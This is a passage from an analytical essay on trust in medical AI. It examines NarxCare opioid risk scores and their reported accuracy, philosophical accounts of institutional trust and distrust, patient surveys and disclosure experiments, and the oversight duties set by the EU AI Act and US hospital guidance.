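The largest input may well help to identify people at risk, since people with an opioid addiction are more likely to overdose than most patients. But treatment for the addiction makes an overdose less likely. A journalist who investigated NarxCare for *Wired* in 2021 describes, in an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, a high-scoring patient whose pharmacies repeatedly refused to fill his prescription for addiction medicine. A pharmacist who refuses because of the score is probably increasing the patient's risk of overdose, which the score is meant to reduce.

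*Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, reports that Bamboo Health draws on health records, court records and histories of sexual trauma. The company denies that NarxCare has ever contained such data, and its published list of inputs includes only prescription records, age and gender.

### What happens after a high score

In August 2022, while waiting for a scan before a hip replacement, Elizabeth Amirault told a nurse practitioner in Fort Wayne, Indiana, that she was in severe pain. She recalled in KFF Health News's *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* that he replied, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

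The *Wired* journalist also heard from a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition of the tissue around the womb. Because of her high score, a hospital stopped her opioids and her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient. She had no drug problem. Her score seems to have been high because prescriptions for her two rescue dogs were in her name, so she appeared to be collecting drugs from several doctors.

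Even a sympathetic doctor can't guarantee treatment. Pain News Network's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* points out that a pharmacy could still refuse to dispense the drug, or an insurer to pay for it, because of the score. These reports show how a high score can harm a patient, but they can't show how often this happens.

Bamboo Health tells clinicians that nothing in NarxCare should be the sole reason for giving or refusing a medicine. In a 2021 press release, the company also cited a federally funded study that found NarxCare effective as an "initial" screener for opioid risk. An initial screen is a reason to ask more questions, but in Amirault's account, the nurse practitioner used the score to end the discussion.

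Patients can't open NarxCare themselves, but they can ask the state for the prescription records behind it and request corrections. That might have helped the woman with the dogs. It wouldn't help Laura, whose records accurately show that she saw all those doctors. She needs somebody to reconsider the conclusion drawn from her records. Bamboo suggests that a patient like her speak to her healthcare provider, or contact the state's database administrator or medical board.

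### How well the scores identify risk

Bamboo Health trained the original Overdose Risk Score on more than 5,000 overdose deaths in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016. The company's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) reports that when it tested the score on later data from another state, the score flagged 63% of the people who had died and 59% of those who had not, which makes it almost useless for telling them apart. The document notes that illicit opioids, which the state databases don't record, had become a much larger cause of death by then.

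The current version should be better. According to the 2024 manual, this version flagged 75% of those who died and 27% of those who did not on the same kind of test. The manual also gives a precision of 73%, which should mean that 73% of the flagged patients had died. But the test included about 400 people who had died and 32,000 who had not, so the score would have flagged about 300 of the first group and 8,600 of the second. That means only about 3% of the flagged patients had died. A precision of 73% would be right only if half of all the patients had died.

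Another table in the manual is even less favourable. It shows that 300 of the 400 people who died scored at least 300, but so did about 20,000 of the roughly 31,000 who survived. A cut-off of 300 would therefore flag 64% of the survivors, not 27%, and about 1.5% of flagged patients would have died, compared with 1.3% of everyone in the test. The two sets of results are inconsistent, and a hospital should ask Bamboo which is right before its doctors use the score.

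Outside researchers tried to check the older version by rebuilding it from the published description, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*). Their models had a precision of 1% to 32%, compared with the 75% Bamboo had reported from its training data. They suggest that undisclosed inputs or data processing could explain the gap.

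A simpler explanation may be that Bamboo's 75% also assumes that half the patients died, while the outcomes Wang and colleagues predicted were much rarer. They had no records of overdose deaths, so they predicted addiction treatment in one data set, where about 1% of patients received it, and opioid-related diagnoses in the other, where about one in nine had them. If a score caught 57% of cases and wrongly flagged 19% of other patients, as Bamboo reported for its training data, its precision would be about 3% in the first data set and 27% in the second. The study therefore doesn't show that NarxCare performs worse than Bamboo's other figures imply, but it does show how badly the 75% could mislead a doctor who took it to mean that three in four flagged patients will overdose.

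A score can also fail by flagging too few people. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) tested a rival product on 704,764 primary care patients. The model flagged only 185 of the 2,362 who overdosed or received an addiction diagnosis within a year, and only 6.9% of the patients it flagged had either outcome.

NarxCare can be sold in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although Wang and colleagues point out that the agency's guidance treats software that produces a risk score as a medical device. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Center for U.S. Policy wants NarxCare off the market* that the Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit, asked the FDA to declare NarxCare misbranded. The agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds.

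Bamboo now describes the score more cautiously. In 2023 it called the score an indicator of the likelihood of an overdose death. It now says the score does not predict whether a patient will have one. But the standard display in the 2024 manual still labels it "Overdose Risk Score", and a busy doctor could easily take that as a prediction.

### Hawley's account of trust and distrust

Laura might say after her visit that she distrusts the hospital. Whether she is saying more than that she expects bad treatment depends on what distrust is and whether people can distrust an organisation.

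*Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) starts from Katherine Hawley's commitment account of trust. On this account, we trust someone when we believe they have a commitment and rely on them to meet it, and we distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it.

Without a commitment, neither trust nor distrust fits. In Hawley's example, a colleague often brings too much lunch and gives away what is left. Someone may come to rely on this, but it would be silly to distrust the colleague for eating it all one day, because she never committed to feeding anyone. A role can carry a commitment without any promise, as a nurse's does. The emergency doctor therefore has a commitment to treat Laura's pain properly, though not necessarily with the drug she asks for.

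Hawley limits the account to relations between people. She grants that we need to fix structural problems to create better institutions, but argues that we don't need to distinguish trustworthiness from mere reliability in groups to do so, because trust is closely tied to reactions such as betrayal, which we direct at individuals. If a hospital wrongly refuses pain relief to one in ten patients with high scores, its managers should reduce that to one in a hundred, and they can do this without deciding whether the hospital has betrayed anybody.

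### Can a hospital betray a patient?

Miranda Fricker, another philosopher, replies that organisations can act on commitments. Their members can jointly commit to values and to procedures that put those values into practice. When someone arrives at an emergency department with a broken leg, staff treat her because the service is committed to giving care and because she plainly depends on it. Fricker thinks we can't fully understand some institutional failures without considering this ethos and how the institution may betray the people who depend on it.

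Klincewicz argues in *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that people misled by a member of an institution are likely to blame the institution as well, because the failure is evidence that it doesn't scrutinise its members properly.

Suppose two hospitals each wrongly refuse pain relief to one in ten high-scoring patients. The first set a bad threshold and is trying to correct it. The second knows that many of its refusals are wrong but leaves the threshold alone because patients with chronic pain take up a lot of staff time. The error rates are the same, but Laura has a much stronger complaint against the second hospital. Hawley could reply that the second is less likely to improve and so is less reliable in the long run. That is probably true, but Laura's complaint is about what the hospital has already done to her, and she would still have it if the hospital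 improved next year for an unrelated reason.

Fricker therefore seems right that the distinction matters when deciding what the hospital owes Laura, such as an apology. Hawley may still be right that it adds little when deciding how to test the threshold.

### Relying on what one distrusts

Suppose Laura's pain returns the following week and she goes back to the same hospital because the next emergency department is 60 miles away. On Hawley's definition, she no longer distrusts the hospital, since she is relying on it. Demir-Doğuoğlu and McLeod think this is a mistake. As De Proost and Pozzi explain, only people with some power can refuse to rely on those they distrust. Black patients in the United States may have good reason to distrust a health system that often treats them worse, but they still need a doctor when they are ill.

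Laura's return is therefore no better evidence of trust than a radiologist's use of the AI viewer. To find out whether she trusts the hospital, staff would have to ask her what other options she had.

Demir-Doğuoğlu and McLeod's other criticism concerns commitments that people don't believe are real. A friend may promise to come to a birthday party when she is plainly too overworked to make it. More seriously, Black Americans may regard a police force's declared commitment to racial equality as window dressing. If Laura's hospital has a poster promising to listen to every patient, she may think the hospital has no real commitment to doing so. Hawley's definition then implies that she can't distrust the hospital to listen, because she doesn't believe it has the commitment. This seems wrong, since an empty promise is a good reason for distrust.

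De Proost and Pozzi add that distrust is also justified when an institution has no commitment but ought to have one. Suppose the hospital has never promised anything about pain relief for patients with high scores and has no plan for treating them. It has broken no promise to Laura. But an emergency department invites people in pain to depend on it, so it ought to have such a commitment, and she can distrust it for lacking one.

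The addition is useful, but it needs an argument in each case for why the commitment ought to exist. Otherwise, anybody who wanted something from an institution could claim to distrust it. The argument is easy to make for the hospital and harder for Bamboo, which has never dealt with Laura and tells doctors to use their own judgement. But a company that sells scores for use on patients surely ought to be committed to describing their accuracy correctly.

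It can also be hard to tell whether an institution lacks commitment. De Proost and Pozzi argue that patients whose care suffers because of NarxCare justifiably doubt that medical institutions are committed to suitable care for all. Patients can reasonably infer this, but a hospital might be fully committed to treating pain and have believed the 73% figure. A better test of its commitment is how it responds after someone shows it the mistake.

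### Institutional opacity

Carel and Kidd use the term "institutional opacity" for the tendency of large, complex institutions to become harder to understand and assess. Hierarchy, jargon and bureaucracy contribute, as do reorganisations that change who is responsible for what. De Proost and Pozzi add machine learning as a cause, because it brings in new parties and another set of decisions that patients can't follow.

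NarxCare's history suggests how far a more transparent model would help. *Automated opioid risk scores* called it a black box because information about its data sources was not public. Bamboo has since published the inputs and weights, and the Overdose Risk Score turns out to use logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. This was a real gain, because researchers can now try to rebuild the model and anybody can see that addiction treatment counts for 30%.

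It does much less for Laura, who still doesn't know her own score, what score the hospital treats as too high, or whether the pharmacist who said the drug was out of stock had looked at her score first. She couldn't learn any of this from the model's equation. Nor could she learn from it how her state has configured NarxCare. State administrators choose which information it displays and set the thresholds for some of its warnings, so the same prescriptions could trigger a warning in one state but not in another.

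This can happen even if no one is hiding anything. As after Joan's fall, Bamboo, the doctor and the state could each truthfully say that someone else made the decision, and Laura would need to know how their roles are connected before she could find the person able to change it.

Opacity also makes it harder for patients to be taken seriously. Pozzi (2024), in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, describes doctors who by default believe a risk score over what the patient tells them. Pozzi calls this a form of testimonial injustice (unfairly giving someone's word too little weight) and argues that it can occur even when the score is accurate.

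Laura can explain that her clinic has a different doctor every week. If her doctor ignores this because of the score, he treats her unfairly, even if she turns out to have been misusing the drug. But he doesn't have to believe everything she says, because some patients conceal drug use and careless prescribing can kill them. Calling the clinic would be a fair response, because her explanation could then change his decision.

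### The care-allocation algorithm

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019, *Science*) studied software that many US hospitals used to select patients with complex health conditions for extra care. De Proost and Pozzi report that the software referred Black patients at a considerably lower rate than white patients.

The software used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments, and her care costs $7,000. Ranking them by cost would put the second woman lower, so she would miss the extra care because she had already received too little.

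A patient could hardly have discovered this bias. People who never hear about a programme don't know that software left them out, and each low score might look reasonable by itself. The hospitals may also have wanted to help their sickest patients. Researchers found the bias by comparing many patients' scores with how ill they were.

Some commentary on the study suggested that Black patients may use less care partly because they distrust the health system. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist, objected that the problem was the medical industry's untrustworthiness, not the patients' distrust. An institutional account helps here because it covers problems that changing the software would not fix. Developers can make the software predict illness instead of cost, which should reduce the bias in its rankings, but the second woman would still have trouble getting appointments.

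### Comparing an audit with institutional analysis

An audit that compares NarxCare's scores with later deaths would miss part of what happened to Laura. Even if the score had been perfectly accurate and she really was at high risk of an overdose, the hospital would still have sent her home in pain, with no other treatment and nobody to hear her explanation. A more accurate score would only help the hospital choose which patients to treat this way. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist quoted in Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, warns that responses such as abandoning patients or forcing them to reduce their dose could increase the risk of overdose.

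Institutional analysis, with its ideas of commitment and betrayal, could not show that the older score flagged 59% of people who hadn't died, or that a measure of cost was keeping Black patients out of a care programme. A hospital with an excellent ethos could have used either product for years without noticing these faults. Institutional analysis also gives a hospital's managers little idea of what to change in the software, whereas an audit might identify a particular input.

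A broader audit could cover some of both. The hospital could count how many patients its doctors refused after a high score, how many of those patients got another treatment, and how often a patient's explanation changed the decision. If no explanation changed a decision in a year with hundreds of refusals, that would be good evidence that the hospital wasn't listening. The audit would not settle whether the hospital had a duty to listen, which depends on what an emergency department owes the people who rely on it.

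## Public trust and the duties of organisations that use AI

Laura's doctor told her that a score had counted against her, but many patients never find out that software played a part in their care. Suppose Anna, who is 62 and has diabetes, goes to an eye clinic in Hamburg for her yearly check. One program marks possible damage on photographs of her retina, another suggests how soon she should come back, and a third drafts the letter to her family doctor. She chose none of these programs and doesn't know that the clinic uses them.

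Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that most people, like Anna, are "subject to" AI rather than users of it. Customers who distrust a product can put pressure on its maker by not buying it, but Anna can't turn down software she has never heard of, so her distrust puts no pressure on anyone.

Standard accounts of trust in AI build on the ability, benevolence and integrity that Mayer and colleagues described. A person judges how trustworthy a system is, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Knowles and Richards think the public cannot complete any of these steps. Anna has no training in image analysis, and even an expert could not keep checking every system they encounter. She cannot weigh risks nobody has described to her. And when she rests her chin on the camera, she is not really deciding to adopt AI.

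They conclude that the public can meaningfully trust AI only as an institution, meaning the wider system that sets rules for organisations and has the resources to enforce them. The clinic and the software companies are organisations inside it. If the clinic uses harmful software and nobody stops it, both the clinic and the institution have failed. A careful ethics board at one hospital doesn't solve the problem, because it answers to the hospital and gives Anna no reason to trust the clinic down the road.

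"Only" seems too strong for healthcare. Anna may trust her eye doctor, just as some hospice caregivers said they would trust a tool because the hospice team recommended it. But the doctor can't examine every program either. Knowles and Richards could reply that Anna's trust is well placed only if somebody with the skill and power to check the software has done so.

### How people come to trust an institution

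Knowles and Richards use the work of the sociologist Anthony Giddens to explain what such trust rests on. Institutions have structures, which are rules and resources that people draw on and sustain by using them. Giddens distinguishes three dimensions of these structures. Signification is the shared language of symbols, such as the white coat that tells patients who is a doctor. Legitimation covers norms and values, which lose their credibility if people break them without consequences. Domination is power over things or people, such as a regulator's power to stop a doctor from practising.

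Knowles and Richards found in 2021 that companies and governments had published many statements of principle for AI, but these gave little guidance on how to apply them. People disagreed about what evidence would show that a system was fair. Laws on discrimination and product safety already applied to AI, but regulators found them hard to enforce when they couldn't tell how a system had reached its results.

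Trust in the institution grows through "facework". The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word for what people do to keep up the image they present to others. Anthony Giddens applied it to large, impersonal systems, which the public meets through representatives such as doctors. In Frens Kroeger's later version, people who trust a representative come to trust the institution if they see the representative using its rules and resources.

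Suppose a nurse at Anna's clinic tells her, "Don't worry, I've used this program for years." Anna may come to trust the nurse. If the nurse instead explains that independent auditors test the program and have made the company withdraw an earlier version, Anna has some reason to trust the system of checks on the program.

Knowles and Richards consider it good facework to admit publicly that a harmful system was found and removed. Bad facework includes making extravagant promises about AI, hiding failures, and letting organisations certify themselves. More surprisingly, it also includes explaining to the public how an AI system works, because this could suggest that patients have to understand the system to be safe.

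Their main practical proposal is that developers should document their systems in a standard form, for expert auditors rather than patients. Decisions about particular systems would then serve as precedents, much like case law. This proposal is in tension with their point that the public cares about whole systems rather than components. A process can be fair despite a biased program, if someone corrects for the bias, or bad despite a perfect one. An auditor who read only the software's documents would not learn whether the clinic's doctors had time to look at the photographs.

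### Surveys of trust in health systems

*Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,039 American adults. About 66% had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them.

People with high general trust in the health system had 4.29 times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly, compared with people with low general trust. For example, if 20 in 100 people with low general trust trusted it to use AI responsibly, about 52 in 100 people with high general trust would. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less likely to trust the system with AI. Knowledge of AI made no significant difference.

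This fits the view that public distrust has little to do with failing to understand the technology. But Nong and Platt measured knowledge with a single true-or-false question, about whether AI tools can recommend treatments to doctors. Both of their questions about trust in AI were also about the health care system, so people who distrusted the system would tend to give low answers whatever they thought of AI. Nong and Platt also didn't ask about laws or regulators, so their survey can't show that people distrust medical AI because they think nobody enforces the rules, which is Knowles and Richards' central claim.

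Growing familiarity with generative AI doesn't seem to be making people more comfortable with its use in healthcare. *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* (Rader, Gertz and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of about 3,100 American adults in May 2023 and a similar number in November 2025. The share who had heard "a lot" about generative AI rose from 26.5% to 42.9%, while comfort with primary care led by AI fell by one percentage point, a change that could be due to chance.

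That average combines opposite changes in the two parties. Comfort with AI-led primary care rose by about 5 points among Republicans and fell by 9 among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so one possible explanation is that people trust AI more when their own side is in charge of regulation. Rader and colleagues didn't test this, and they recruited participants online rather than by random sampling. If this explanation is right, a strong regulator might reassure only the people who trust the government that runs it.

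People can trust the health system and still worry about AI. In a survey from Singapore, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, 83% of respondents reported some or a lot of trust in the health care system, but 51% had some or a lot of fear that AI would unintentionally harm people.

The idea that patients want somebody else to guarantee safety has better support. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports that 94% of 524 American adults thought it at least very important for their trust that doctors had training in AI's limits and errors. Patients can't check that training themselves, so they have to rely on medical schools and whoever licenses doctors. In a British study of screening for diabetic eye disease, *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes*, patients and staff raised concerns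 about governance and who would be accountable for AI errors.

### What researchers ask about

The evidence on institutions is thin partly because researchers seldom ask about them. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on public trust published between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 28 (68%) examined trust in an algorithm, seven in software such as chatbots, four in the people involved, and only three in organisations. Only about half of the papers defined trust.

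This choice affects what a survey can find. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 43.6% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give them accurate information about their diagnosis. Suppose Anna had taken part. She has no opinion of AI, but she would accept any program that her clinic had tested and a regulator had approved. She might give a low rating because she knows nothing about the software, or a high one because she is thinking of the clinic that tested it. Either way, the researchers would record her answer as an attitude to AI.

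A manager who reads that fewer than half of patients trust AI may decide to buy a more accurate program or print a leaflet explaining it. Neither would help much if the patients were really worried about how the hospital would use the software. Questions about algorithms are still useful for people who choose a health chatbot for themselves, because they are the ones using it, but much less useful for patients like Anna.

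Godinho Nascimento and colleagues propose a framework with four levels: the individual, social relations, organisations and institutions together, and the technology. This improves on asking about algorithms alone, but it puts the clinic and its regulator on the same level, so researchers who follow it could still miss the distinction Knowles and Richards draw.

### Telling patients that AI was used

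A hospital might hope to earn trust by being open about its use of AI. Experiments suggest that openness has a small cost.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults made-up advertisements for family doctors, some of which said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. People rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic. On a five-point scale, trustworthiness fell from 3.88 without any mention of AI to 3.66 with AI for administration and 3.62 with AI for diagnosis. The drop for administration is hard to explain as a judgement of medical accuracy, because tasks such as booking appointments don't involve diagnosis. People may have been reacting to the kind of doctor who would advertise using AI.

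Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, separated the effect of AI writing a reply from the effect of attributing the reply to AI. They sent imaginary exchanges between patients and clinicians to members of a patient advisory committee at Duke, and 1,455 responded. A human or an AI had written each reply to the patient, and the researchers attributed it to the doctor, to AI or to nobody, regardless of who wrote it.

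Participants were more satisfied with the replies AI had written, by 0.30 points out of 5, and felt more cared for. But they were 0.13 points less satisfied when the label named AI rather than the doctor. The two effects didn't interact, so when both are labelled honestly, an AI reply should still score about 0.17 points higher than a doctor's. Participants rated unlabelled replies about the same as those labelled as the doctor's, which suggests they assumed a human had written the unlabelled replies.

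A hospital that cared only about satisfaction would therefore let AI write the replies and not tell patients. Cavalier and colleagues reject this, because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from. They also asked participants to rank five ways of disclosing AI's role. The most popular, which a third put first, was that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". If AI wrote the draft and the doctor only glanced at it, that wording would be misleading, and patients would like it because they wrongly believed the doctor had written the message.

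How a doctor uses AI may affect patients' trust more than whether she uses it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany in which people imagined visits to an eye doctor much like Anna's. In the first, with 489 participants, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when AI only highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis.

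The second experiment, with 570 participants, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. When she looked at it together with the images, trust was 0.64 points lower if the AI suggested a diagnosis than if it only highlighted features. When she formed her own opinion first, the gap shrank to about 0.18 points and was no longer significant. In line with this result, several participants commented that they feared a tired doctor would just pass on whatever the AI recommended.

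The participants were mostly students in their twenties, and no one's eyesight was at risk, but their preference is sensible. The arrangement they preferred resembles the German screening software that alerted radiologists only after they had judged a mammogram clear. Some participants also said they would trust the decision more if the doctor explained the AI to them in detail, which counts against the claim that such explanations damage trust.

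Disclosure alone may not convey any of this. In the second experiment, 189 of the 850 people who started could not correctly say afterwards how or when the doctor had used AI, and the researchers excluded them. Anna is likely to remember even less from a leaflet in a waiting room. She also can't see whether her doctor looked at the photographs first, so she can rely on a promise to work in that order only as far as the clinic can enforce it.

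None of these experiments varied whether an auditor or regulator had approved the AI. Researchers could easily do this by telling every participant that the doctor used AI, then telling some that the hospital had tested and approved it, others that a regulator had, and the rest nothing more. If the regulator's approval had a large effect, that would be the most direct evidence yet for the model Knowles and Richards propose.

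### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to write the kind of rules they wanted. It divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers. The law firm Taylor Wessing quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", other than for personal purposes. The company that sells the retinal software is a provider, and Anna's clinic is a deployer.

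The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and most diagnostic software is in this group. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including decisions about who qualifies for public services. The table gives the main duties.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess the system's conformity with the Act, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark | In some cases, assess the effect on fundamental rights |
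| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign oversight to suitable people and support them |
| Data | Train and test the system on suitable data | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| During use | Keep the logs it controls and correct faults | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it poses a risk |
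| Information | Give deployers instructions | Tell staff and, for Annex III systems, the people affected by decisions |

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

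The division makes sense because each party controls something the other doesn't. The software company can add a button that rejects the program's suggestion, but only the clinic can give the doctor time to decide whether to press it. The word "authority" also addresses the complaint that American nursing assistants have to watch over systems they may not overrule. The word "support" is vaguer. The Act doesn't limit how many images one doctor may check in an hour, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a clinic could train its doctors well and still give them 20 seconds for each patient.

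Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most Annex III systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96* gives the Act's accompanying explanation, which lists healthcare and social services among these public services. A council that used AI to help decide who qualifies for home care would therefore have to make the assessment. But the duty doesn't extend to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so Anna's clinic would not have to make one for its retinal software. The Act's rule on telling people about high-risk decisions would not apply to her either, since it also covers only Annex III systems.

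None of the high-risk duties applies yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Knowles and Richards think public trust depends on such standards and authorities.

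Medical device law already covers most diagnostic software, so Anna has some protection in the meantime. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. If the clinic's website has a chatbot, Anna should be told that it is one. The rule doesn't apply to the program that reads her photographs, because she doesn't interact with it.

The high-risk rules will also miss many older products. Legal 500 reports that a system on the market before the relevant date falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply either way. A private clinic that buys retinal software in July 2028 could use it for years without these duties applying. The exception may also give companies a reason to delay major improvements.

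### Guidance for American hospitals

The United States has no equivalent law for hospitals, but it has influential private accreditors. The largest, the Joint Commission, accredits or certifies more than 22,000 healthcare organisations. In September 2025, it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems, technology companies and others.

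The guidance asks hospitals to set up policies and a governance structure for AI, protect patients' privacy and be open with them, secure their data, monitor the quality of tools in use, assess risk and bias, and train staff. It also encourages them to report safety incidents involving AI to a voluntary scheme that conceals who made the report. The two organisations said that practical playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

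The guidance covers what happens inside a hospital more fully than the AI Act does. A sepsis model that works well in one hospital can fail in another, so it is sensible to ask each hospital to keep monitoring the model it uses. But the guidance is voluntary and a hospital can ignore it without penalty, so in Giddens's terms it provides norms and a shared language but little power.

Confidential reporting also conflicts with good facework. A hospital is more likely to admit that an alert failed if it won't be publicly named, and other hospitals can learn from the report. But patients then never see anybody remove a harmful system. Confidential reports of ordinary medical errors have the same problem. One compromise would be to withhold the hospital's name but publish the product's name and what its maker changed.

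### Building distrust into oversight

The AI Act and the American guidance both depend on people who check AI. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), starts from evidence that these people often check it badly, because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Laux acknowledges that the AI Act addresses overseers' competence but finds that it gives little guidance on making their oversight effective.

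Laux's remedy comes from democratic theory. Democracies hold elections and let courts review government decisions partly on the assumption that people with power will sometimes misuse it. The hope is that citizens can trust a government more if its design doesn't require them to trust any particular politician. Laux applies the same thinking to AI oversight in six principles. The table gives examples of what each might mean at Anna's clinic.

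| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Justification | A doctor gives a reason for accepting or rejecting a doubtful result |
| Periodical mandates | The clinic reappoints overseers only after reviewing their work |
| Collective decisions | Two doctors decide the most serious cases |
| Limited competence of institutions | The person who bought the software doesn't also judge whether it works |
| Justiciability and accountability | Anna can challenge a decision before somebody with the power to change it |
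| Transparency | The clinic publishes how often doctors overrule the software and how often they turn out to be right |

This kind of distrust is built into the procedure and isn't a judgement of any particular doctor. Anna's doctor may be excellent, but the clinic still asks for reasons because it can't tell in advance which doctor will start approving results without looking at them.

The proposal fits well with the case for visible enforcement, and it addresses why anyone should trust the auditors, a question Knowles and Richards leave open. But each principle has a drawback. Collective decisions can discard good warnings along with false alarms, as arbitration did in the London breast screening experiment. Replacing overseers regularly would waste the familiarity with a system's faults that Wood wants handlers to develop. Written justifications, like a care assistant's visit logs, take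 time from the work. The clinic would do better to ask for reasons only in doubtful cases and in a random sample of the rest.

### What a certificate can prove

Certification can reward paperwork. Suppose two hospitals would both pass an inspection that checks only documents, because each has an AI policy, a committee that meets monthly and a training record for every doctor. In the first, the committee noticed that the retinal software was missing damage in photographs from an old camera, and stopped using it with that camera. The second hospital uses the same software and the same camera, but nobody there has looked at the results.

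Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, help explain why. They describe the AI Act as an infrastructure of trust that works through "proxies of trustworthiness", requirements that stand in for the quality people care about. Some proxies are unavoidable because neither Anna nor an inspector can watch every decision. But Ho and Caals point out that a hospital may have complete, up-to-date procedures and still not deserve trust if its staff don't apply them faithfully.

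An inspector could ask for proxies that are harder to fake, such as a list of what the hospital changed last year because of its monitoring. Another test would be to mix old photographs with known diagnoses, some with wrong software results attached, into the doctors' normal work and count how many of the errors the doctors caught. A hospital could still prepare for this test, but the best way to prepare would be to check the software's results properly.

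The same weakness means that people can trust an institution more than it deserves. Knowles and Richards seem too optimistic when they argue that trying to earn the public's trust forces an institution to become more worthy of it. A certificate reassures patients whether or not the inspection was any good, and the messages at Duke show that patients can be slightly more satisfied when they don't know what happened. Knowles and Richards do warn that companies could use documentation to whitewash AI, and they endorse displaying a certificate only if it is based on a genuine audit. But patients can't tell a genuine audit from a weak one, so the argument holds only if someone inspects the certifiers and withdraws their authority when they approve bad systems.

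Conversely, even a rigorous certificate might reassure few of the people with most reason to worry, if distrust is mostly a response to bad experiences such as the discrimination reported in Nong and Platt's survey. Some of these people have to use the hospital anyway, so the hospital's patient numbers may never reflect their low trust.

### Organisations that can't assess what they buy

Rules for deployers assume that deployers can carry them out. In June 2026, a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the AI Act reported through IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many deployers saw compliance as "the vendor's job" and had little evidence of their own about how they used and monitored their systems. Some of this may be laziness, but a small organisation, like the family doctor with the mole-reading software, may also see too few cases to collect meaningful evidence.

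Suppose Anna's clinic checks 500 people with diabetes a year, and ten of them have damage that needs urgent treatment. Software that misses 10% of such cases will miss one a year on average, and software that misses 30% will miss three. With so few cases, a clinic using the worse software would still see one miss or none in about one year in seven. Twenty such clinics together would have 200 urgent cases a year, and on average the better software would miss 20 of them and the worse software 60, a difference too large to explain by chance.

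It therefore makes little sense to require each clinic to prove by itself that the software is accurate. The provider, a regulator or a large health service should pool the results, and clinics should have a duty to send them in. Anna's clinic would still be responsible for the checks that nobody else can make. It can find out without a statistician whether its camera takes usable photographs and how long its doctors spend on each patient.
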